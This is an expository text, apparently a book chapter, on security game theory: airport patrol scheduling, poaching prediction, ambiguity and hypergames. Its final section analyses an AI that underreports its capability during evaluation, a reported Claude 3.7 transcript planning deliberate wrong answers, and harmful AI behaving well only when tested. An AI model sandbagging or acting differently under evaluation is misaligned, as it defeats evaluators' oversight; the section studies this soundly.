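Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that gives every deployment the same probability. On one day, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams on the uniform schedule scored −1.47. The comparison used the same payoffs and attacker behaviour that ARMOR is optimised for, so ARMOR could not have scored lower than the uniform schedule with the same number of teams. The result shows how much weighting the deployments helps if the model is right.

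There is little evidence from the airport itself of how well ARMOR worked. Police arrested several people at its checkpoints, typically for trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. *AI for Social Impact* adds that the rarity of security incidents made ARMOR especially hard to evaluate. ARMOR most clearly improved on the previous routine, in which a checkpoint that was active one day was inactive the next. Anyone who understood that pattern could pick a day when a checkpoint would be inactive, but almost any random schedule would have prevented this.

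ARMOR also assumes that the attacker knows the patrol probabilities, which he would have to learn by watching. In one published week the police never used checkpoint 4, and in the next they used it for about one placement in seven. An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that the road was always clear. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns that the Stackelberg model may not fit every security problem. An attacker who never watches faces a simultaneous game, and one who watches briefly faces something between a simultaneous game and a Stackelberg game.

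### Attackers who make mistakes

A perfect attacker changes targets abruptly. At the two terminals, he always attacks the large one when c is 0.62 and never does when it is 0.63. The quantal response model makes the change gradual. If Uᵢ is his expected payoff from target i, then

P(attack i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

When λ is 0, the Attacker chooses each target with equal probability whatever the Defender does, so his responsiveness is zero. As λ rises, he chooses the better target more often, and he almost always does when λ is very large. The table lists the best patrol for several values of λ, then the expected losses from that patrol and from two fixed alternatives.

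| λ | Best c | Loss, best patrol | Loss, c = 0.625 | Loss, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 4.00 |
| Perfect | 0.625 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

If the attacker doesn't respond to patrols, the Defender should always patrol the large terminal, where a patrol prevents the most damage. Most of the shift away from that advice happens at low values of λ, so knowing whether attackers respond to patrols matters much more to her than knowing how precisely they respond.

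The fourth column shows a weakness of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. At 0.625 the attacker is indifferent between the terminals, and the theory assumes he will attack the small one, which is better for the Defender. An attacker who makes occasional mistakes attacks each terminal half the time, and the Defender loses 2.75 instead of 2.5. Slightly more coverage of the large terminal gives him a clear reason to avoid it.

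Laboratory experiments support allowing for mistakes. Researchers had people play the attacker against computed patrols, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that defenders did better when their patrols allowed for attackers with bounded rationality, meaning limited ability to find the best option. A later refinement, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what the attacker sees:

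Ûᵢ = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

*CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which SUQR predicted attacks better than quantal response. Under quantal response, which uses expected utility, ten more percentage points of coverage lower the attacker's expected payoff by 1 at the large terminal and by 0.6 at the small one. Under SUQR, the added coverage has the same effect at both terminals, which may be closer to how people judge a target than multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

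The laboratory is a favourable setting for these models. Experiments produce many choices among a few targets, as *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues) points out, while a park has thousands of targets and very few recorded attacks.

### An attacker who may not respond at all

Quantal response describes one attacker who responds imperfectly. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, consider an attacker who is strategic with probability q and otherwise ignores the defences. The Defender divides a budget among targets. If she spends cᵢ on target i, which is worth xᵢ, an attack there succeeds with probability exp(−k × cᵢ), where k measures how effective the spending is. Her expected loss is

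L = q × Σ hᵢ × exp(−k × cᵢ) × xᵢ + (1 − q) × Σ h′ᵢ × exp(−k × cᵢ) × xᵢ

A strategic attacker sees the spending and attacks wherever the expected damage is greatest, which determines h. A non-strategic attacker follows fixed probabilities h′ that the Defender knows.

Shan and Zhuang apply this to 47 US urban areas and the $675 million in federal security grants for fiscal year 2004. They value each area by its expected property losses from terrorism, from $413 million for New York down to $0.2 million for Fresno. They compare a Defender who wrongly assumes the attacker is always strategic with one who wrongly assumes he never is.

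Take their case in which k is 0.01 (per $1 million spent) and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit New York or Chicago. The Defender who relies on the game spreads the money over six cities so that the expected damage from an attack is the same in each. The Defender who relies on the forecast spends everything on New York and Chicago, and a strategic attacker goes to San Francisco. Their expected losses, in millions of dollars, are:

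| Budget based on | Non-strategic attacker | Strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Forecast | 7.5 | 57.0 |

The forecast does better only if 7.5(1 − q) + 57q is below 20.9, which means the probability that the attacker is non-strategic must be above 0.73. That was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's 12 main cases. When they varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 0.58, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 0.5 in extreme cases.

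Knowing q exactly reduces the loss only slightly. With even odds of a strategic attacker, the loss is $20.5 million under the best possible budget, $20.9 million under the game's budget, and about $32 million under the forecast's. A Defender who has no idea whether her opponent watches the defences can therefore safely act as if he does.

The result depends partly on the crudeness of the forecast, which gives San Francisco no chance of an attack and so leaves the city with no protection. If the non-strategic attacker is instead equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the forecast and the game lead to the same budget. The comparison is therefore strongest as evidence against using forecasts that rule out attractive targets. The model also assumes that a strategic attacker wants exactly the outcomes the Defender fears and that no defence would deter him from attacking.

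### Learning from ranger records

Poachers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park catch animals mainly with wire snares, which rangers look for on patrol. The rangers' records list where they walked and what they found, so any attacks they missed go unrecorded.

Nguyen and colleagues built CAPTURE to deal with this. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same set of nodes for each period and adds arrows from one period to the next. The park becomes a grid of more than 2,500 cells, each one kilometre square, and every cell has a hidden node for whether poachers attacked it and an observed node for whether rangers found anything. Two equations connect them. In both, the logistic function turns a weighted sum of the listed factors into a probability:

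P(attack) = logistic(attack in the last period, current patrol coverage, terrain and animals)

P(find | attack) = coverage × logistic(terrain and animals)

Patrols appear in both equations because they may discourage poachers and reveal their snares. To estimate the weights, the computer starts with a guess, uses it to calculate how likely each hidden attack is, re-estimates the weights from those probabilities, and repeats until the weights barely change.

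Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on four years of records at a time and tested it on the fifth. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random cell where rangers found poaching above a random cell where they did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. For poaching of commercially valuable animals, CAPTURE scored 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. A version of CAPTURE without the link to past attacks scored 0.71, so most of the gain came from other improvements, such as allowing for missed snares and using more features of the terrain.

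The weight on patrol coverage was negative, so poachers attacked heavily patrolled cells less. Nguyen and colleagues call this the first real-world evidence that patrols affect poachers. But the weight ranged from −0.7 in 2011 to −17.39 in 2014. Increasing coverage by ten percentage points would cut the odds of an attack by 7% with the first weight and by 82% with the second. The weight was only −1.78 in 2013, and successive four-year training periods share three years of records, so the tenfold jump in 2014 suggests an unstable estimate rather than a sudden change in the poachers.

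### Decision trees against the network

Kar and colleagues found CAPTURE disappointing at forecasting where poachers would strike. It sometimes gave 80% of the park's cells an attack probability of nearly 100%. They think this happens because CAPTURE is trained to predict what rangers find, which depends on the product of the attack and detection probabilities. An attack probability of 0.9 and a detection probability of 0.1 therefore fit the records as well as 0.1 and 0.9. CAPTURE also needs the current period's patrols, which nobody knows when making a forecast.

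Their alternative, INTERCEPT, takes a majority vote of five decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about a cell. Some trees also include a question about whether the cell is close to others with predicted attacks. The table compares the models on two years of data not used to train them. Precision is the share of predicted cells where rangers found poaching, and recall is the share of cells with known poaching that the model predicted.

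| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching everywhere | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| CAPTURE, past patrols only | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The version of CAPTURE that could make forecasts was barely more precise than predicting poaching everywhere. INTERCEPT did much better, including in 2015, when a change in how rangers collected data made prediction harder. CAPTURE also took about six hours to train, and INTERCEPT's rules were simple enough for a conservation expert to check. Kar and colleagues removed about 10% of the test data because it contradicted the training data, which would raise any model's scores above what it would achieve in practice.

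In training, INTERCEPT counts a cell as attackable if rangers found signs of an attack there at any time in the period, so its trees learn which places attract poachers under the usual patrols. Despite its success, it doesn't model how poachers would respond if the patrols moved, which a Defender planning to move them needs to know. An accurate map of current risk can leave that question open, as the 2006 bioterrorism assessment did.

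### Tests in the parks

Rangers tried INTERCEPT for a month in two seldom-patrolled areas that it rated as risky, each about nine square kilometres. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares and one active snare. Kar and colleagues count 25 findings, against a historical average of 2.28 a month, but 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing. Without trespassing, the comparison is 6 against about 2. The trial included no low-risk areas for comparison.

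In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017) ran a controlled test of a model that combines decision trees with a network linking neighbouring cells and successive years. The model uses the network only where there are enough records to support it. Over five months, rangers walked about 452 kilometres in 27 areas that differed in predicted risk. They found more than three times as much snaring in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones, and twelve times as much per kilometre. The two ratios imply that they walked only about a quarter as far in the high-risk areas. Rangers usually find more in the first kilometre they walk in an area than in the tenth, so the figure per kilometre may exaggerate the difference. Finding more than three times as much snaring with less walking is still good evidence that the model can distinguish high-risk areas from low-risk ones.

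*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) extended the tests to Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, in areas of high, medium and low predicted risk. Rangers found poaching in 38 cells at Murchison Falls and removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in one month. They found no poaching in Srepok's low-risk areas, although they patrolled them about as much as the others.

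The same paper describes a patrol planner that avoids cells where the prediction is uncertain, and reports that it detects 30% more snares on average. Xu and colleagues calculated this figure rather than measuring it in the field, and they scored each plan with a formula that penalises uncertainty, which favours plans that avoid it. Over time, such a planner could also leave the least-known parts of a park unexplored.

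### Whether patrols deter poachers

These field tests show that models can help rangers find snares, but none measured whether poachers changed their behaviour after a patrol. Rangers' records are poor evidence of this because the patrols that might deter poachers also determine what rangers record.

Suppose two cells have the same amount of poaching, with ten snares in each, and rangers find 10% of the remaining snares with each kilometre they walk. They find 1 snare if they walk one kilometre in the first cell, and about 5.7 if they walk eight in the second. An analyst comparing the totals could wrongly conclude that patrols attract poachers, and one comparing the finds per kilometre (1 and about 0.7) could wrongly conclude that patrols deter them.

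This may also affect CAPTURE, which assumes that the chance of finding a snare is proportional to coverage. Such a model would predict eight times as many finds in the second cell, and the shortfall could look like deterrence. Some of CAPTURE's negative weight on patrols could therefore come from the diminishing returns of searching.

Dobson, Milner‐Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, used a simulated park to test which methods can detect deterrence. More patrolling reduced poaching by up to 20% in some runs and had no effect in others, and poaching could also rise or fall for unrelated reasons. The most common method, plotting finds per unit of patrol effort against effort, sometimes showed deterrence where there was none and sometimes missed it. Plotting the change in finds per unit of effort against the change in effort gave a clear downward slope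 when deterrence was present and a flat line when it was not. This second method worked less well when the researchers did not know how quickly poachers react, and the simulation did not account for poachers moving to another part of the park.

Real data have given weaker results. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, review earlier research, including a study of changes in patrols and finds at four protected areas, which detected deterrence of snaring at only one. They argue that such studies look at whole parks and miss what happens within them. Their own model uses records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls from 2010 to 2016. Each cell has its own baseline, and the log-odds of finding poaching there are

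baseline + β × current effort + γ × past effort

Because the model includes current effort, γ should measure the effect of earlier patrols separately from that of searching harder now. γ was negative in every version of the model. For three-month periods in Queen Elizabeth, 1.4 kilometres more patrolling in a cell cut the odds of a find in the next period by about 7%. For yearly periods, an increase of one standard deviation cut them by 26%. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) repeats the result for Queen Elizabeth and uses it as a basis for planning patrols.

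The close agreement between the two parks' estimates is some reason to doubt them. The yearly coefficient is −0.306 in both parks, and the average baselines are −8.563 and −8.559. Murchison Falls' three-month results also nearly match Queen Elizabeth's monthly ones. Two parks with very different rates of recorded poaching are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. Some rows may come from the same data, or the fitting procedure may have stopped close to its starting values. Xu and colleagues also give no standard errors, so a reader can't tell how precise the estimates are.

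When they replaced past effort with past finds, the yearly coefficient strengthened to about −0.52. They conclude that poachers react most to losing their snares. This is plausible because poachers and rangers rarely meet. Only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth were direct sightings of poachers. But a model that compares each cell with itself over a few years can produce this result by chance alone. Suppose a cell has a find in the third of six years and none in the others. The find is followed by an empty year, while one of the four empty years before the last year is followed by a find, so finding a snare appears to prevent a find the next year. This distortion is greatest when there are few periods, and the yearly data have at most seven.

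Xu and colleagues also conclude that deterred poachers move to nearby cells, because finds are more likely in cells whose neighbours had past finds. Clustering would produce the same pattern, since rangers will find snares in several cells of an area where poachers are working, whether or not the poachers have been displaced. INTERCEPT's trees use this clustering to make predictions. If poachers do move, the effect on wildlife depends on how many leave the park, which Xu and colleagues leave open.

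Deliberately varying the patrols would give better evidence. Dobson and colleagues describe a randomised trial of police foot patrols in Philadelphia, in which violent crime fell after 12 weeks, but only in areas that started in the top 40% for crime. A park could assign extra patrols to cells at random, then send a separate team to search all the cells with equal effort. Comparing the number of snares in cells with and without extra patrols would show whether patrols deter poachers locally, and searching the surrounding cells would show whether the poachers had merely moved.

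## Two targets and a better-informed attacker

A Defender who fears an attack that has never happened can't experiment the way park rangers can when they vary their patrols and see what poachers do. Her experts may also have no good reason to prefer one probability to another. Brown and Cox show how much this can matter with an invented example in which an attacker chooses between two plans and the best defence depends on what he learns before choosing.

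Plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and both sides know this. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The Defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can make only one attempt and wants only to succeed, so he picks the plan with the better chance.

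### What the attacker can find out

If the attacker can't research the plans, he chooses B. Heavy defence against B then gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 million lives, and light defence against both gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 million.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 0.6 probability that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which works with probability 0.3, so the overall probability that he succeeds with A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The expected loss is now (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.12 × 1) = 0.18 million under heavy defence against B and 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 million under light defence.

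In the third case, he can find out whether each plan would work. Brown and Cox assume that he uses A whenever it works, so A succeeds with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If he preferred B when both would work, the losses would be the same as in the second case. But an attacker who could research only A would also produce the third row of the table, because he would prefer certain success with A to a 60% chance of success with B.

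| What he can learn | Loss, heavy defence of B | Loss, light defence of both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Whether B works | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| Whether each works | 0.342 | 0.144 |

Heavy defence against A loses at least 0.45 million in every case, so the Defender can ignore it.

The attacker's research matters only if it can change his choice. If it moved B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, he would still choose B every time, and heavy defence against B would still be best.

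Brown and Cox also claim that the Defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then gives up 28% of the time. This is wrong by their own figures, because the attacks he abandons would have failed anyway and the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

### Worst cases and regrets

The uncertainty set, meaning the probabilities consistent with what the Defender knows, has three members here. The attack probabilities for A and B could be (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.42), depending on the attacker's research. (Brown and Cox's summary misprints the 0 for A as 1.)

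The worst-case rule from the fuel depot is called maximin expected utility, because it maximises the lowest expected utility over the set. Written in terms of losses, with 𝒫 for the set, the rule chooses the defence d that minimises

max E_P[loss from d], over all P in 𝒫

The worst case is 0.342 for heavy defence and 0.144 for light defence, so the rule picks light defence of both targets.

Regret is the difference between the loss from a defence and the loss from the best defence in the same scenario. Light defence has a regret of 0.06 if the attacker can learn nothing, and none otherwise. Heavy defence has no regret in that scenario, but regrets of 0.036 and 0.198 in the other two. A Defender who minimises her largest regret therefore also chooses light defence.

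If she can rule out the third scenario, the two rules lead to different choices. Light defence still has the smaller worst loss, 0.144 against 0.18, but heavy defence now has the smaller worst regret, 0.036 against 0.06. The choices differ because regret, unlike maximin, includes how much she gives up by choosing light defence when the attacker turns out to know nothing.

If she can put a probability r on "no research", she needs neither rule. Between the first two scenarios, heavy defence is better when

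0.06r + 0.18(1 − r) < 0.12r + 0.144(1 − r)

or when r is above 0.375. Between the first and third scenarios, the threshold is 0.767.

These figures hold only if the attacker ignores the defences. If he could see them and wanted to kill as many people as possible, he would respond to heavy defence of B by attacking A instead. The defender would then lose at least 0.3 million, whatever he could research. With light defence, she would still lose at most 0.144 million. Light defence would therefore be better in all three scenarios, so she would not need to guess what he knows.

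### Intervals in a Bayesian network

An uncertainty set can also go inside a Bayesian network. A credal network replaces the single probabilities in the network's tables with intervals or other sets of probabilities, and calculates the highest and lowest answers they allow.

For example, the insurer assigned a probability of 0.6 to the fuel depot having guards. If g and n are the chances of an attack with and without guards, the probability of damage is 0.24g + 0.2n. With g between 0.1 and 0.3 and n between 0.2 and 0.9, this is between 0.064 and 0.252. Once damage has occurred, the probability that the depot had guards is between 0.12 and 0.64, compared with 0.375 in the original network.

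The upper limit comes from setting g at 0.3 and n at 0.2, which describes an attacker who prefers guarded depots. If the insurer rules him out by requiring n to be at least g, the limit falls to 0.55. Separate intervals leave out such links between an attacker's choices, so an analyst has to add them. The work also grows quickly with the number of intervals, since checking both ends of 20 intervals requires testing more than a million combinations.

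### Equilibrium between cautious players

In a game, the attacker may respond to the Defender's caution as well as to her defences. One way to model this is a robust game, in which players know only a set of possible payoffs and judge each strategy by its worst expected payoff over that set. Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed the model in 2006 for games with finitely many options. In *Robust games*, Radi (2017) extends it to a broader class of payoffs and links its equilibria to epsilon-Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

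Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, replace Harsanyi's single prior with a set of priors for each player. Each player updates on private information and then applies the maximin rule. Kajii and Ui prove that an equilibrium exists when the numbers of players, options and states are finite.

Caution of this kind can provoke an attack. In the deterrence game with a possibly shielded attacker, the Defender should follow through only if the chance of a shield, w, is at most 0.001. Suppose she knows only that w lies between 0 and 0.0015. If she treats every value as equally likely, she uses the average, 0.00075, and follows through. Ordinary attackers stay away, and her expected payoff is about 0.25. If she uses the maximin rule, she plans for 0.0015 and bluffs. An ordinary attacker who knows her rule and her range then attacks, and her payoff is −1.

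Kajii and Ui have an example in which a tiny chance of danger changes what both players do. In a security version of it, a Defender can keep a port open or close it. An open port is worth 1 to her normally and −2 if there is a bomb, and a closed port is worth 0. The chance of a bomb is 1%, so keeping the port open is worth 0.97 on average.

She then gets a sensor that shows red or blue. If there is a bomb, the two colours are equally likely. If there isn't, nobody knows how often each appears. When the sensor shows red, she can't rule out that red appears only when there is a bomb, so the chance of a bomb could be anything from 0.5% to 100%. Under the maximin rule, she closes the port. The same reasoning applies to blue, so she closes it whatever the sensor shows. A shipping company that wants to send ships only to an open port must keep them away, even though it is sure the chance of a bomb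 is 1%.

She would have done better to ignore the sensor. The problem comes from updating every prior in the set. A different rule updates only the priors that made the observed colour most likely. Under that rule, the chance of a bomb is 0.5% and she would keep the port open. An analyst using sets of priors must also choose an updating rule, and that choice can determine the advice.

Ambiguity can also reduce the number of equilibria. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) describes investors who gain only if enough others invest. Each receives a good or bad signal that is correct with an unknown probability p, between 1/2 and 1. An investor with a good signal expects a share 2p(1 − p) of the others to have a bad one. This share is largest when p is 1/2, so a cautious investor plans for half of the others to stay out, and doesn't invest. Ui finds that staying out is then the only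 reasonable strategy for everyone, whereas there could be several equilibria if everyone knew the signal was worthless.

In *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty*, Konczer (2025) bases an equilibrium on regret instead. In his example, an attacker can take a hill route or a valley route, and a defender can guard one of them. An attack on an unguarded route succeeds, unless the army is in the hills and a storm destroys it. Neither side can put a probability on a storm.

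Each player chooses a best response to an implied storm probability, the one that maximizes that player's own expected regret. In the only equilibrium, the defender guards the hills with probability 0.29 and acts as if the chance of a storm were 29%, while the attacker goes to the hills with probability 0.59 and acts as if the chance were 59%.

Under the maximin rule, each side would instead plan for the weather that hurts it most. The attacker would plan for a storm, so the Defender would always guard the valley, leaving the hills open to an attack that would succeed in calm weather. Konczer proves that his method never makes a player certain of one state when the uncertainty matters to that player. In the two-target example, a Defender who used his method and could randomise would act as if "no research" had probability 0.767, the value at which her two defences are equally good.

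### Losses as whole distributions

An expected loss can hide disagreement among experts. Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, preserve the disagreement by making each payoff a whole probability distribution. They study stealthy, multi-stage intrusions tailored to one organisation, and in their example the attacker has eight routes through a network of three machines. Some experts may rate a software patch as highly effective, while others think it useless because the attacker may already have installed a back door. Averaging their ratings would make the patch look moderately effective, though none of them expects that.

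Rass and colleagues know little about the attacker's aims, so they assume he wants whatever hurts the Defender most. The resulting equilibrium limits her losses even if he wants something else.

Their rule for comparing two losses, L₁ and L₂, prefers L₁ if there is some k₀ such that

E(L₁ᵏ) ≤ E(L₂ᵏ) for every k ≥ k₀

High powers magnify large losses, so the rule ranks options by their worst outcomes first. When damage is divided into categories, the preferred option is the one with the smaller probability of the worst category, and the next category matters only if there is a tie.

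This rule is very cautious. In the two-target example, suppose nine experts in ten think the attacker can't do any research and one thinks he can check plan B. With heavy defence of B, the probability of a million deaths is 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012. Light defence makes that outcome impossible, so the rule selects it, even though the expected loss is 0.122 million with light defence and 0.072 million with heavy defence. The rule would still select light defence if only one expert in a thousand expected research. For the first two scenarios, the rule in effect raises the threshold for r from 0.375 to 1.

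The method also treats the share of experts who hold an opinion as the probability that the opinion is correct. This preserves the spread of opinions but still produces a single distribution that the experts might not accept.

The distribution of losses is worth examining even without this rule. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (2022) gives a small game in which the Defender's possible losses are 2, 3, 4 and 6. In equilibrium her expected loss is 3.6, but she loses more than that 56% of the time, so reserves set aside to cover the average loss would usually be too small.

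The same article warns that games with distributions as payoffs may have no ordinary Nash equilibrium. It proposes a lexicographic equilibrium, in which both sides give the worst damage strict priority. At this equilibrium, the attacker can't make the worst damage more likely by changing only his own strategy, but he may be able to make lesser damage more likely.

### Players who see different games

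A hypergame describes players who are mistaken about the game. Each player has a private version of the game and may or may not know that the other's version differs.

The fuel depot example was a hypergame when the Defender kept her fire-fighting equipment secret. She still posted guards, as the attacker expected, so he had no reason to question his understanding of the game.

If guards cost 30 instead of 15, the Defender would do without them, because with the equipment she expects to lose only 25 at an unguarded depot. In the attacker's version, she expects to lose 50 there, so he would mistakenly expect guards. Finding none might make him suspect that something has changed.

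*Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) looks for equilibria in which this doesn't happen. In moving target defence, a Defender keeps changing how she protects a system so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned. In the model, she knows the system's true configuration and how likely the attacker is to hold each possible view of it. An equilibrium is strategically stable if neither side wants to switch, and cognitively stable if neither sees the other do something unexpected.

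Zhang and colleagues give a test for both kinds of stability. The analyst finds the equilibrium of the game in which the Defender moves first, then checks whether a set of linear equations has a solution. If so, the equilibrium is stable in both senses. In simulated games with five to ten targets, every equilibrium that passed was stable, and at least 75% of the stable ones passed, so failing the test doesn't prove that an equilibrium is unstable.

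They also prove that the Defender's strategy still holds when her beliefs about the attacker's view are slightly wrong. The largest error it can tolerate depends on the payoffs and could be tiny.

A Defender can lose heavily even in a stable equilibrium that everyone expects. In the model, she also has better information than the attacker, but at the two targets the attacker may know more.

### The cost of caution

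The usual objection to worst-case reasoning is that it gives too much weight to unlikely attackers. Suppose the Defender of the two targets has good evidence that "no research" has probability 0.95, with the other 5% on an attacker who can research both plans. The expected loss is 0.074 million lives with heavy defence of B and 0.121 million with light defence. Insisting on light defence would lose about 47,000 more lives on average.

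But an uncertainty set should reflect such evidence. If she is confident only that r is at least 0.8, the worst expected loss is 0.116 million with heavy defence and 0.125 million with light defence, so even the maximin rule favours heavy defence. The objection is decisive if the set includes every imaginable attacker, but much weaker if it excludes probabilities that the evidence has made implausible.

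A single prior has the opposite fault, because it can make ignorance look like knowledge. A Defender with no idea what the attacker can learn might give the same probability to every scenario she lists. If she lists only the first two, heavy defence is better, at 0.120 million against 0.132 million. If she also lists the third, light defence is better, at 0.136 million against 0.194 million. The recommendation changes because she added a scenario, and a report that gave only the final probabilities would not show this.

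She can avoid both faults by comparing the range of r she can justify with the threshold at which the advice changes. That threshold is 0.767 when the attacker either knows nothing or can research both plans. If all her experts put r above 0.8, she should choose heavy defence, even if they disagree about the exact value. If their estimates run from 0.5 to 0.9, the better choice depends on which estimate is right. Over that range, light defence would lead to at most 34,000 more deaths on average than heavy defence, while heavy defence could lead to as many as 69,000 more than light. That is a reason to choose light defence unless she can narrow the range.

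## An AI system that misreads its evaluation

The Defender of the two targets knew what the attacker wanted but not what he could find out. In a hypergame, players can also disagree about the game itself, with each side certain of its own version. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams to cover such disagreements. In its example, a human tests an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. She wants to know whether the AI reports its capability honestly, but the AI believes she is testing for dangerous capability, a test it would fail by appearing too capable.

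### Two versions of one test

The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI knows which it is and reports one or the other, and the human then decides whether to deploy it. It gets 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. The two versions of the test differ in what she sees and what she wants:

| | Human's version (correct) | AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capability and report | Report only |
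| Her payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| Her payoff from refusing | 0 | 0 |

In the human's version of the game, she deploys the AI only if its report matches the capability she has seen. The AI's best response is to report honestly, and both sides get a payoff of 1.

In the AI's version, her only evidence is the report. If the AI always reports low capability, she learns nothing from a low report, and deploying is worth (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 5) = 0.4 to her, so she deploys. If she would refuse after a high report, the AI cannot do better than always reporting low. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the AI's version, but only because high capability is rare. If its probability were above 1/6, she would refuse an AI that always reported low.

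Now let each player follow the equilibrium of their own version:

| Capability | Probability | Report | Human's decision | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | Low | Deploys | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | Low | Refuses | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A highly capable AI hides its ability, and the human refuses to deploy it. Compared with honest reporting, the AI's average payoff falls by 0.2 and the human's by 0.1. The human would have lost more by relying on the report alone, because she would have deployed the dishonest AI as well and her average payoff would have fallen to 0.4.

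Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this behaviour is not an equilibrium in either version. In the human's version, the AI would gain by reporting honestly. In the AI's version, the human never sees the capability, so she cannot compare the report with it. But the same outcome can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the human's version if she plans to refuse every highly capable AI, even an honest one, because the AI would then gain nothing from honesty. That plan is an empty threat, since she would lose 1 by refusing an honest AI, so subgame perfection excludes it.

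Both sides would gain if the human could correct the AI's mistake, but telling it that this is an honesty test may not be enough. A human who was really testing for dangerous capability would also want the AI to believe that, because honest reports would raise her payoff from 0.4 to 0.9. Showing the AI that she already knows its capability would be more convincing. A false report could then no longer help it pass a capability test, so it would gain nothing by hiding what it can do.

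The AI might also be unsure which test it faces. Suppose it assigns probability h to the honesty test. If its capability is high, an honest report leads to deployment in the honesty test and refusal in the capability test, while a low report has the opposite results. An AI that wants to be deployed should therefore report honestly when h is above 0.5.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real test record in which both readings appear. The documentation given to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 stated that high performance in biology would prevent deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers to keep its score below 50%. It then reinterpreted the exercise as "a test of ethical behavior" and submitted correct answers. This transcript shows that a model's answers can depend on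 what it takes the test to be, though one transcript can't show how common such reasoning is.

Kovařík and colleagues also show what goes wrong when an evaluator assigns fixed probabilities to an AI's behaviour. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or to have harmful aims, and a harmful one misbehaves in 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. If the AI passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is harmful fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a harmful AI that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would also pass, so the odds would stay even. In that example the evaluator is wrong about how the AI chooses its actions, whereas in the misread evaluation the AI is wrong about the evaluator.

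### A tree of beliefs

An incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID) consists of a set of players, a set of subjective MAIDs, and a label for the one that is correct. A subjective MAID is a network together with each player's probabilities over the whole set of subjective MAIDs. Because these probabilities can refer back to the same set, a few subjective MAIDs can describe an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The evaluation needs only two:

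| If this version is correct | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty test | Honesty test | Capability test |
| Capability test | Capability test | Capability test |

We can find what the human thinks the AI thinks by starting in the first row. There, she is certain that this is an honesty test, which leads back to the same row, where the AI is certain that it is a capability test. She therefore knows that the AI is mistaken. The AI's beliefs lead to the second row, where both are certain that this is a capability test. The AI therefore thinks that both sides know this is a capability test, that both know that they know it, and so on.

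Foxabbott and colleagues draw these beliefs as a tree. The correct network is at the root, and each network has a branch for each player, leading to the network that player believes in. *Beyond Common Knowledge*, an extended abstract by Bai and Zhong, proposes a similar structure called a Belief Forest, which compresses long chains of nested beliefs.

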